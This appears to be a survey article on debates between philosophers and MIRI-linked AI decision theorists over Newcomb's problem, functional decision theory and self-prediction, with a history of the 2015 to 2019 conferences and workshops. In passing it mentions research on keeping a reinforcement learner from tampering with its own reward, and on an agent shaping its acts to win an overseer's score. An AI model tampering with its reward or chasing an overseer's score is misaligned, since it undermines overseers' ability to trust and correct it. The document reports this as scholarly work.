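# Exchanges between philosophers and AI decision theorists: conferences, workshops and online debates since 2015

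## The two groups and the decision theories they dispute

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. Philosophers have argued over its foundations for more than half a century, and much of the argument concerns cases in which someone predicts the agent's choice in advance. Since the late 2000s, a second group, interested in artificial agents, has worked on the same cases. Since about 2015, the two groups have met at conferences, refereed and co-written papers, and argued on blogs and forums. They share most of their examples and much of their mathematics, but they disagree about which choices are rational, and perhaps about what a theory of rational choice is for.

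### What each group publishes and wants

The philosophers mostly hold university posts and publish in journals such as the *Philosophical Review*, *Synthese* and *Analysis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* surveys their literature and suggests that many of them seek principles that pick out the rational choice in every possible decision problem, realistic or not. Some have other aims. *The End of Decision Theory*, for example, argues that decision theory describes how a certain idealised decider decides, that this description is useful because it helps explain real behaviour, and that people should not try to copy the decider.

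The AI decision theorists cluster around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which works on the safety of advanced AI. They write technical reports and preprints, but much of their debate takes place in posts and comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites that serve them much as journals serve academics. Some of their writing addresses philosophers directly, such as *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The forum literature is still growing. A July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, recasts the group's recommendations as a kind of cooperation with one's past self, to make them more palatable to people who find them absurd.

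AI decision theorists have practical reasons for their interest. Programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, so Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), expect AI systems to deal frequently with copies of themselves and with people who have forecast their behaviour. They want a theory they could write down as a step-by-step procedure. MIRI's researchers hope to understand good reasoning well enough that designers need not rely on trial and error, though they don't expect engineers to install such a theory in a machine unchanged. It is disputed whether they and the philosophers are asking the same question.

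### Newcomb's problem and the meaning of "if"

Both groups start from expected utility. To evaluate an act, one lists the states the world might be in, assigns a number (a utility) to the outcome of the act in each state, multiplies each number by the probability of that state if the agent performs the act, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

The two theories disagree about how to read "if" in P(S if A), the probability of a state S if the agent performs an act A. In evidential decision theory (EDT), it is an ordinary conditional probability, P(S and A) divided by P(A), which measures how likely the state is given the news that the agent performs the act. In causal decision theory (CDT), it measures how likely the state would be if the agent were to perform the act, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. The two probabilities differ when an act is evidence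 of something it does not cause. A coin toss can be evidence in this way. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss has no influence on the second.

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The boxes' contents are already fixed, so the agent's choice cannot change them.

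For an EDT agent, taking one box is strong evidence that box B is full. The sums are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares's paper misprints EDT's larger figure as $999,000.) A CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to box B's being full, and since its act cannot affect the contents, it uses the same *p* for both options. One box is then worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Two-boxing therefore dominates, because it does better whether box B is full or empty.

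Dominance arguments can fail when the act affects which state obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He overlooks the fact that studying affects whether he passes. The textbook method avoids this mistake by requiring the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an online textbook, illustrates the requirement with a similar student. Newcomb's problem complicates the requirement because the prediction is causally independent of the act but closely correlated with it. Causal decision theorists hold that causal independence is the kind that matters, so they regard the argument for two-boxing as sound, unlike the student's.

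The usual reply is that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. Causal decision theorists accept this but deny that it bears on whether the act is rational. They say the predictor rewards an irrational disposition. They can even grant that a person who expects to meet such a predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, while holding that taking one box is a mistake once the boxes are in place. Much of the later argument between the two groups is about whether this separation of act and disposition is legitimate.

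EDT may not recommend taking only one box, despite the arithmetic. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence her choice would give her about the prediction. On this view, she learns nothing new about the prediction by choosing, so EDT, too, recommends taking both boxes. Critics of this "tickle defence" reply that some agents lack such self-knowledge and that a decision theory should work for them as well.

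In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor filled box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent does see two full boxes, CDT still favours taking both. EDT now does too, because the agent already knows what is in box B and its choice gives no further evidence about the contents. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, while taking only box B yields $1,000,000. A good predictor can foresee this reasoning, so agents who follow either theory will nearly always find box B empty.

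The other variant is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin. Two agents who reason in the same way, and know it, sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the prediction, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same. A CDT agent defects because its choice has no effect in the other room, and it ends up with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because its cooperation is good evidence that its twin will cooperate too. This version is closest to the concerns of people who think about software, since two copies of a program are literally twins.

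### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. They illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7,336 on one display can infer what is on the other, because both results depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two calculators that both happen to be pink do not have this relation with respect to colour, because one would still be pink if the other were green.

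They argue that a reliable predictor and the agent are related in the same way as the two calculators. The predictor has a mental model of the agent's decision function, and her forecast depends on that function's output. For each option, the agent should therefore suppose that its function outputs that option, change everything in its picture of the world that depends on the function, and leave the rest unchanged.

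To make this exact they borrow the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Pearl's operation do(X = x) sets a variable to a value, recomputes everything downstream of it, and touches nothing else. If V is the utility of the result, x what the agent has observed, P its probabilities and G its graph, the two theories select the act *a* that maximises these quantities:

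- CDT: E[ V | do(Act = *a*), Observation = x ]
- FDT: E[ V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*) ]

A CDT agent intervenes on its physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on a variable that stands for the output of its decision function. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from that variable to both the act and the prediction. If the output is set to "one box", the probability that box B is full is 0.99, and if it is set to "two boxes", the probability is 0.01. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000.

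FDT's numbers agree with EDT's, but its reasoning is different, as an old counterexample to EDT shows. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, and a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On the usual reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because a lesion does not compute or model anyone's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the example, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish. They advise philosophers to drop the problem as "badly confused".

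The equations also treat observations differently. A CDT agent that sees a full box conditions on the box being full. An FDT agent instead uses the observation to pick the variable it intervenes on, which is the output of its function *upon seeing a full box*. In the transparent version, it then reasons that if this output is "one box", the predictor has probably foreseen it and filled the box, and if the output is "two boxes", the box is probably empty. If the agent would take both boxes on finding box B empty, one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. So the agent gives up $1,000 while looking at the million, because it compares its situation with one in which it would have seen something else. Most of the philosophers' resistance to FDT starts with this reasoning.

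Yudkowsky and Soares defend the result by comparing it with a case that many people judge the opposite way, Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents would see nothing to gain by paying, so they would refuse. The driver detects this beforehand and leaves them to die. Yudkowsky and Soares say the case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with rescue in place of the million.

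Their mechanical blackmail case works the same way. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay and so make themselves targets. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. The FDT agent pays if the error rate is above 0.1%.

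| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Newcomb's problem, both boxes seen full | two boxes | two boxes | one box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion (usual reading) | smoke | abstain | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Mechanical blackmail, letter received | pay | pay | refuse |

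The argument for the right-hand column is that agents who choose this way end up with more. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal that then rejected it, described the underlying idea in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) as the view that we should measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Causal decision theorists reject this measure, so the table alone cannot settle the dispute.

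Yudkowsky and Soares try to meet this difficulty with a notion of fairness. A predictor could pay only agents that choose whatever comes first in the alphabet, but that would not make choosing alphabetically rational. They informally call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, not on how the agent arrived at that behaviour. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, since the predictor does not care why anyone takes one box. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they have been able to construct. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness, which leaves the claim hard to test.

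They also argue, independently of the scores, that a correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists accept this consequence. James Joyce, who wrote one of the standard books on CDT, said in a 2015 conversation that such inconsistency over time is rational.

FDT's weakest point, which its proponents state themselves, is that it requires reasoning about logical impossibilities. If a function yields "one box" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6,288 and 1,048 make 7,336. Supposing that it had yielded "two boxes" means supposing something impossible, and philosophers have no agreed account of such counterpossibles. The 2017 paper gets around this by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on what, logically as well as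 causally. Pearl described how to learn causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done so for logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and it was still open six years later. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) restates FDT as a version of CDT that selects a decision rule instead of an act and uses a logical notion of causality. It concedes that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know. The FDT column above is therefore only as reliable as the graphs that FDT's proponents drew by hand. The graph seems obvious for exact copies, but not for a human predictor who goes by hunches or for two voters who think somewhat alike.

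FDT had two forerunners. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009. Under UDT, an agent should follow the policy (a rule from possible observations to acts) that looked best by its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) of 2010 added to the agent's causal model a logical fact about what its algorithm outputs. *Newcomb's Problem*, on the Alignment Forum, describes this fact as affecting both the prediction and the act. According to Rob Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), UDT and FDT superseded TDT because TDT gave what MIRI's researchers considered wrong answers in some cases where only the updateless agent pays, and "FDT" was meant as an umbrella term for UDT-style approaches.

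### How to tell what an exchange achieved

The fact that philosophers and AI decision theorists met and argued is weak evidence that either side influenced the other. It is stronger evidence if a participant later withdrew or amended a claim. For example, an AI decision theorist might give up the claim that FDT does best in all fair problems, or a causal decision theorist might concede that a theory is defective if it recommends its own replacement. Narrowing a claim also counts if the author did it in response to the other side.

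New work is another sign, whether it is a paper with authors from both groups or a result someone produced to answer an objection. The content matters more than who wrote it, since two people can write a paper together without either changing their mind.

The hardest test is whether a view spread from one group to the other, which requires knowing where each group stood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT is the prevailing view among philosophers who distinguish it from EDT. Among AI decision theorists, Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who took part in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, regarded both updatelessness and the choice between causal and evidential reasoning as still under debate. He believed that those who had thought about it much agreed that an agent controls the policy of every agent that sufficiently resembles it. Causal decision theorists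 deny this, so a philosopher who came to defend it in a journal, or an AI decision theorist who came to doubt it, would be clear evidence that a view had spread.

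## The 2015 Cambridge conference and the workshops that followed it

In May 2015, philosophers and AI decision theorists met for six days at Newnham College, Cambridge, for a conference called "Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence". The Cambridge philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price were the lead organisers. MIRI (2015) announced the event as a joint project with the university's philosophers and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that studies threats to humanity's survival. Ahmed wrote in his call for participants, *Self Prediction in Decision Theory and AI*, that MIRI was funding the conference and that two British philosophical bodies, the Analysis Trust and the Mind Association, were funding graduate bursaries. Registration was free and open to anyone until the places ran out.

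According to the University of Cambridge's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence Conference*, the event was about agents whose confidence about what they will decide affects their deliberation. Philosophers and AI decision theorists both had reason to care about such agents. A philosopher may ask whether someone who is still deliberating about Newcomb's problem can sensibly give a 70% probability to taking both boxes. The question is practical for a program that can read its own code, because the program might prove what it will do before doing it.

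The provisional programme had 19 talks, most in two-hour slots, plus a tutorial by Ahmed for newcomers and a public lecture by Stuart Russell. Academic philosophers gave twelve of the 19. James Joyce, Alan Hájek and Jenann Ismael spoke on predicting one's own choices. Wlodek Rabinowicz, Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson spoke on plans and on consistency over time, which matters to the objection that a CDT agent would rewrite itself. Kenny Easwaran classified Newcomb-style problems, and Preston Greene, who later wrote a chapter in defence of judging decision theories by their success, connected CDT with the argument that we may be living in a simulation. Russell and Joseph Halpern, both computer scientists with no post at MIRI, gave two more talks.

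The remaining five had ties to MIRI. Nate Soares, Patrick LaVictoire and Benja Fallenstein worked there, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford was a research associate, and Vladimir Slepnev, a Google employee, had attended a MIRI workshop. MIRI afterwards counted "at least six" talks on its technical agenda, but the sixth on its list is Russell's public lecture. In its report, MIRI listed the talks' titles and thanked the organisers but did not record any discussion, so the conference has to be judged by what the speakers argued and by what they did later.

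### The talks from MIRI's circle

Soares's talk, "What is a what if?", was about the central difficulty of FDT, two years before any statement of the theory was published. He and Fallenstein discussed a similar problem in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, published the same year. They argued that a deterministic program needs an account of counterpossibles to compare its options, and they tried two approaches, one that uses graphs, as FDT later did, and one that searches for proofs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), they presented logical counterfactuals and the choice of whole policies as the most promising ways to overcome the faults they saw in standard theories.

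Slepnev's talk worked out the proof-based approach in detail. In the slides for *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, he asked which decision is correct when the agent can reason without limit, and disclaimed any interest in modelling people or building efficient software. He represented both the agent and its world as sentences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such sentences can refer to what the axioms prove, including about the sentences themselves.

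His first example is an offer of chocolate. Let A be true if the agent says yes, and let U be true if it gets the chocolate. Two equations define the situation:

- U ↔ A (the agent gets chocolate if and only if it says yes)
- A ↔ Provable(A → U) (the agent says yes if and only if it can prove that saying yes leads to chocolate)

The first equation makes "A → U" easy to prove, so the agent says yes and gets the chocolate. If the offer is reversed so that only "no" earns chocolate, a proof that yes leads to chocolate would also be a proof that the agent does not say yes. But finding that proof would make the agent say yes, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. The agent therefore says no and again gets the chocolate. Slepnev remarked that A, although only a sentence of arithmetic, seems to be trying to make U true.

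He treated Newcomb's problem in the same way, with a perfect predictor. Write O for "the agent takes only the opaque box", P for "the predictor expects this", K for "the agent gets the $1,000" and M for "the agent gets the million". Then:

- P ↔ O
- K ↔ ¬O
- M ↔ P

The agent goes through the possible winnings from best to worst and takes the first act that provably secures them. It first looks for a proof that one-boxing yields both the million and the $1,000. Since a one-boxer never gets the $1,000, this would prove that the agent does not one-box, yet finding it would make the agent one-box. The agent then looks for a proof that two-boxing yields both sums, which would likewise prove that it does not two-box and yet make it two-box. So neither proof exists, provided that arithmetic proves only truths. The agent moves on to the next-best result, the million alone, finds at once that one-boxing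 secures it, and takes one box.

This procedure does not require the agent to imagine an impossible act. It uses the ordinary logical conditional, "if A, then B", which is true whenever A is false. Normally, an agent that knew it would not perform an act could therefore "prove" that the act leads to any outcome. Slepnev's rule guards against this by making the agent perform any act that it proves it will not perform.

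A causal decision theorist can accept all three equations and still reject one-boxing. She can reply that P ↔ O records a perfect correlation, which nobody disputed. She denies that an agent should treat the prediction as depending on its choice, but an agent following Slepnev's rule does exactly that, because it acts on whatever the equations imply. The equation linking P to O plays the same role as the hand-drawn arrows in FDT. The talk therefore showed how to specify a one-boxing agent exactly, but not that one-boxing is rational.

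The slides also apply the method to the absent-minded driver. To get home, a driver must go straight on at one junction and turn off at the next, but the junctions look identical and he cannot remember whether he has passed one. If he always does the same thing, he never gets home. Slepnev gives him a coin to toss at each junction and lets the agent choose what to do on heads and what to do on tails. If the driver continues on heads and exits on tails, he gets home when the tosses come up heads and then tails, which has a one in four chance. The opposite rule does equally well. The agent is choosing a policy, as in UDT, and finds it by the same search through proofs. Slepnev ended with the cases he could not yet handle: agents that prove things about one another, and agents that are uncertain about mathematics, their own code or their own values.

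LaVictoire's talk covered the case of several agents and presented "modal agents", which he and five co-authors, including Yudkowsky, had described in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). In that paper, two programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* explains that the simplest interesting program is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. This looks circular when FairBot meets a copy of itself, because each program needs a proof that the other cooperates before it can cooperate.

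A theorem of the logician Martin Löb resolves the circularity. If a system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", then it can prove C. Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If C were provable, each program would have a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and C would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove C, and both programs cooperate.

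In the twin version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation depended on the two agents reasoning in the same way. Barasz and colleagues removed that condition. Their agents can cooperate with differently written programs, but never with one that defects against them. This result doesn't count against CDT. A CDT agent asked to submit a program to such a tournament could submit FairBot, since the opponent will read the code and respond to it. The result is most useful as mathematics, and it shares its tools with Slepnev's work. *A primer on provability logic* recommends the same logic for modal agents and UDT.

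Fallenstein treated Löb's theorem as an obstacle. Fallenstein's talk shared its title with a January 2015 technical report by Fallenstein and Soares. *Vingean Reflection* is about how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are much more intelligent than it is. The agent cannot work out each of their actions in advance, because it would then already be as intelligent as they are, so it has to trust them on general grounds. A natural ground would be that the successor acts only on what it can prove. But if the successor uses the same axioms, the agent needs to show that whatever those axioms prove is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that could show this for every statement could prove every statement, including false ones, and so would be inconsistent. This problem has little to do with Newcomb's problem, and it concerns self-prediction only in that the agent is predicting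 a later self.

Armstrong's talk was closer to an existing philosophical debate. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Philosophers disagree over whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of one half or one third. In *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong (2011) asks how she should act, not what she should believe, and concludes that the answer depends on how the agents involved care about one another.

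Suppose, for example, that Sleeping Beauty can buy a ticket at every waking that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and that she knows she will decide the same way each time. At a price of *x* dollars, she gains 1 − *x* at each of two wakings if the coin landed tails, and loses *x* once if it landed heads. She should pay up to two thirds of a dollar if she cares about the total over all wakings, or up to half a dollar if she cares about the average per waking. She can work out either price without deciding what probability to give heads. She decides for all her wakings at once, much as an FDT agent decides for every place where its procedure runs. Armstrong had put the paper online in 2011, so he was presenting an established proposal.

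### The workshops of 2017 to 2019

Price later started a series, "Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence", with Yang Liu of Cambridge and Stephan Hartmann of LMU Munich. Their institutions were CSER, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) in Cambridge, and the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. According to the series' website, DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the opening workshop at Trinity College in July 2017 was meant to build a community and identify useful research programmes. LCFI lists the speakers for the second workshop, in Munich in July 2018, and the third, in Canberra in August 2019. Nobody from MIRI spoke at any of the three workshops.

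| Meeting | Speakers | Philosophy | Computer science, incl. machine learning | MIRI and its circle | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge 2015 | 19 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Cambridge 2017 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Munich 2018 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Canberra 2019 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The counts go by each speaker's main field and are approximate, since several speakers work in more than one. The 2015 row leaves out the tutorial and the public lecture. Machine learning had no dedicated speaker in 2015 but was better represented later. Pedro Ortega of Google DeepMind spoke in 2017, Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind in 2018, and the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich in 2019. It is unclear whether the organisers stopped inviting MIRI or MIRI lost interest.

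Both the speakers and the subjects changed in 2017. Three of the ten talks were about agents with limited computing power, a topic Slepnev had deliberately set aside. Halpern described two ways of modelling them. One reduces an agent's utility according to the complexity of the program it chooses to run, and the other restricts the agent to a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Ortega proposed a measure that weighs the value of a decision against the effort of reaching it. Thomas Icard asked why designers of artificial agents use randomness so widely when the standard theory gives it almost no role. Three other talks were about causal models. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn examined reasons for thinking decision theory might matter little to the future of AI.

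Two of the 2017 talks addressed the dispute between the groups. R.A. Briggs, a philosopher at Stanford, argued that real cases in which decision rules disagree are rare, and that one can often handle them by redescribing the problem rather than choosing between the rules. If so, much of the quarrel over Newcomb's problem matters little in practice. But the abstract does not discuss software that people can copy and inspect, which was Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for expecting these cases to be common. Johannes Treutlein, then at TU Berlin, spoke in Munich the following year on how the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems differs between humans and machines. His was the only title on the programme that mentioned such problems.

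The other was "New Work for Decision Theorists", in which Ramana Kumar presented joint work with Daniel Kokotajlo. They distinguished the question of which norms govern means-end reasoning from the question of which decision procedures to install in AI systems, institutions and, where possible, ourselves. CDT and EDT, they said, are the most popular answers to the first question but clearly poor answers to the second. They hoped to persuade decision theorists that work on the second question exists and matters, and suggested that some might have been doing it all along. A causal decision theorist can agree with much of this, since she already accepts that an agent may profit from a disposition to one-box.

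Kumar, who attended the 2017 workshop, is also its clearest link to MIRI's research. He worked at Data61, an Australian research organisation, and specialised in machine-checked proofs. In slides from January of that year, Kumar (2017) discussed how formal logic could model an agent's reasoning about a more powerful agent, a MIRI research problem that Fallenstein had presented in 2015.

In 2018 the organisers moved further from the original subject. CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan to connect decision theory with quantum information theory, social network analysis and causal inference. Everitt spoke on aligning the goals of reinforcement learners (systems that learn by pursuing a reward), and Tina Eliassi-Rad on fairness in machine learning. The third workshop was held at the Australian National University, alongside a project there on the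 ethics of machine intelligence. CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence III* lists it as invitation-only, whereas the public could register for the 2015 and 2017 meetings. Joyce spoke again, and Hájek helped organise the workshop.

### What the organisers wanted, and the papers that resulted

The organisers explained their purpose in a special issue of *Synthese*. Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021), in *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"*, say that coping with AI requires a new research community with links across disciplines and countries and to policymakers and technologists. They call building this community an engineering challenge "of a 'sociological' kind". They thought decision theory suited to the task because philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists already use it. Their examples of machine decisions are the ranking of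 news feeds and recommendations about sentencing and parole. The editorial dates the start of the series to 2017 and mentions neither MIRI nor the 2015 conference.

The series met that aim reasonably well, since it brought together people who would not ordinarily share a programme. The editors measure its success by the variety of authors and disciplines. They do not claim that anyone changed sides over Newcomb's problem, and judging by the workshops' programmes, few speakers seem to have tried to persuade anyone to.

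The special issue contains seven papers, some from the workshops and others from an open call. It reappeared as a 185-page book in October 2022, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online (2022). DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (2021) gives the abstracts. Four of the papers deal with topics that have no direct bearing on the dispute over Newcomb's problem: incomplete preferences, the probabilities in causal networks, data compression as a condition of intelligence, and how to keep a reinforcement learner from tampering with its own reward. Kumar and Everitt, who had spoken at different workshops, wrote the paper on tampering with two others, though the series may have played no part in their collaboration.

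Easwaran's paper has the longest history at these meetings. He presented "Towards a classification of Newcomb-style problems" at Newnham, and *A classification of Newcomb problems and decision theories* came out six years later. He sorts the problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that makes act and state correlate. He sorts decision theories by the point or points in that structure where the agent is imagined to intervene. CDT and FDT fit this scheme easily, as rival choices of where to intervene. Easwaran also notes that some theories suggest a conflict between several notions of rationality that all matter. His work is the best evidence that the 2015 conference influenced later philosophy, but the evidence is modest because he had started the project before the conference.

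Caspar Oesterheld's paper considers an agent that wants only a high score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of some outcome. The agent uses one decision theory to pursue its score, and the overseer may use another to calculate it. Oesterheld works out which of the two describes the agent's behaviour in which situations. Suppose the overseer watches the agent choose in Newcomb's problem, cannot see into the boxes, and scores each act by its expected value under EDT. One-boxing then earns the higher score. Since the act causes the score, even an agent that reasons by CDT will take one box. A designer therefore could not predict such a system's behaviour from the agent's decision theory alone.

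In the remaining paper, Reuben Stern, who had spoken in both 2015 and 2017, considers whether causes must come before their effects. He argues that assuming they must helps an agent tell when it may use dominance reasoning, the reasoning behind two-boxing. The paper gives causal decision theorists a tool for applying their theory, which its abstract does not challenge.

### After 2019

The organisers planned a fourth workshop at Peking University for August 2020 but cancelled it because of Covid. They wrote "We will be back!" in the 2021 editorial, but DECISION-AI still listed no further workshop in June 2026. A joint project with the workshops' name ran from 2020 to 2024 with money from a partnership between Cambridge and LMU Munich. LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes plans for conferences, lectures and joint publications. It sets out the same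 questions as the editorial, on rational machines and transparent decisions, and does not mention Newcomb's problem or MIRI.

There also seems to have been no comparable meeting in 2025 or 2026, with academic philosophers and MIRI-style decision theorists on the same programme. Philosophers have kept working on the subject of the 2015 conference among themselves. CSER reports a smaller Cambridge workshop on AI, decision theory and severe uncertainty, at which Ahmed, Price, Liu and Catrin Campbell-Moore spoke but nobody from MIRI did. Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision*, an April 2026 draft for the Aristotelian Society in London, discusses the ordinary case in which a person predicts that she will do what she has strong reason to do. Hieronymi observes that most philosophers have written about unhappier cases, such as Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he will never write a review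 he ought to.

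## Can an agent predict its own choice while making it?

Someone choosing between red and white wine may have a fair idea which she will order. Her waiter can reasonably put the chance of red at 70%, but philosophers disagree about whether she can rationally assign a probability to her own choice while she is still making it. Philosophers approached the question behind the 2015 Cambridge conference in this way, while AI decision theorists approached it through programs that can prove what they will do.

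### The thesis that deliberation excludes prediction

The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up the view that an agent cannot predict its own choice while making it as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this view. According to the weak thesis, an agent who is choosing among some options gives none of them a probability of zero or one. According to the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn are the main defenders of the strong thesis, and Huw Price has argued for a version of it. Hájek rejects the strong thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), where he calls it "DARC", for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences" (credences are degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities).

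The strong thesis covers only the agent's own options, and only while she is deliberating about them. The waiter may predict her order, and she may predict what she will drink next week. But the thesis spreads to anything she takes to be correlated with her choice. If the probability of an event E depends on whether she does A, the rules of probability give:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

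So if an agent has a credence in E and knows how E depends on A, she is committed to a credence in A. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor and thinks box B is 70% likely to be full. By the formula, her credence that she will take one box must be (0.70 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01), or about 70%. If the strong thesis is right, she may not have a credence about what is in the box. Hájek draws the same consequence for a twin who will choose as he does, namely that he may not have a credence about the twin's choice while he deliberates.

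Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things one can bring about at will, but Hájek replied that he does not find it absurd.

### The betting argument

Defenders of the strong thesis usually start from the idea that bets measure credences. If an agent is equally willing to buy or to sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45. On this account, 0.45 is also her credence that it will rain. Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument that this method fails for the agent's own acts. In terms of the wine, it goes as follows:

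1. She values the white wine $4 more than the red. Someone offers her a bet that pays if she orders the red.
2. If she takes the bet and orders the red, she gains the prize minus the price. So the bet makes the red more attractive than the white if this net gain is over $4.
3. A bet that costs $10 and pays $15 is therefore worth taking, because she can order the red and come out $5 ahead. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 is not, because the gain is only $2.
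4. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, two thirds. If she had a betting rate for ordering the red, it would give the same verdict on both. So she has no betting rate.
5. If credences are betting rates, she has no credence that she will order the red.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why bets fail to measure what an agent expects to choose. They start from Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who in 1926 defined degrees of belief through choices among gambles. An agent does not control which of two prizes she gets from a gamble on the weather, but a gamble on her own act just adds a known sum to one of her options. We can learn from her response which prize she prefers, but not what she expected to do.

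Rabinowicz objects that step 3 assumes too much. The agent risks $10 to gain $5, which is sensible only if she is sure that she will order the red once she has bet on it. That requires her to be certain of her own rationality. But then she could also be certain, in an ordinary case, that she will not choose the worse option, and even the weak thesis rules out that certainty.

He therefore repairs the argument by dropping the certainty. The offer of the bet gives her a reason to order the red, which makes her more confident that she will, so her response cannot reveal what she believed before the offer. But this version seems to rule out predicting later choices too. A bet offered today on what she will drink next month would also give her a reason to drink it, yet Levi accepts that she can predict next month's choice. If she forgot the bet as soon as she made it, it could not influence her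 later. A defender of the thesis can reply that she has no time to forget when she bets and chooses at the same moment.

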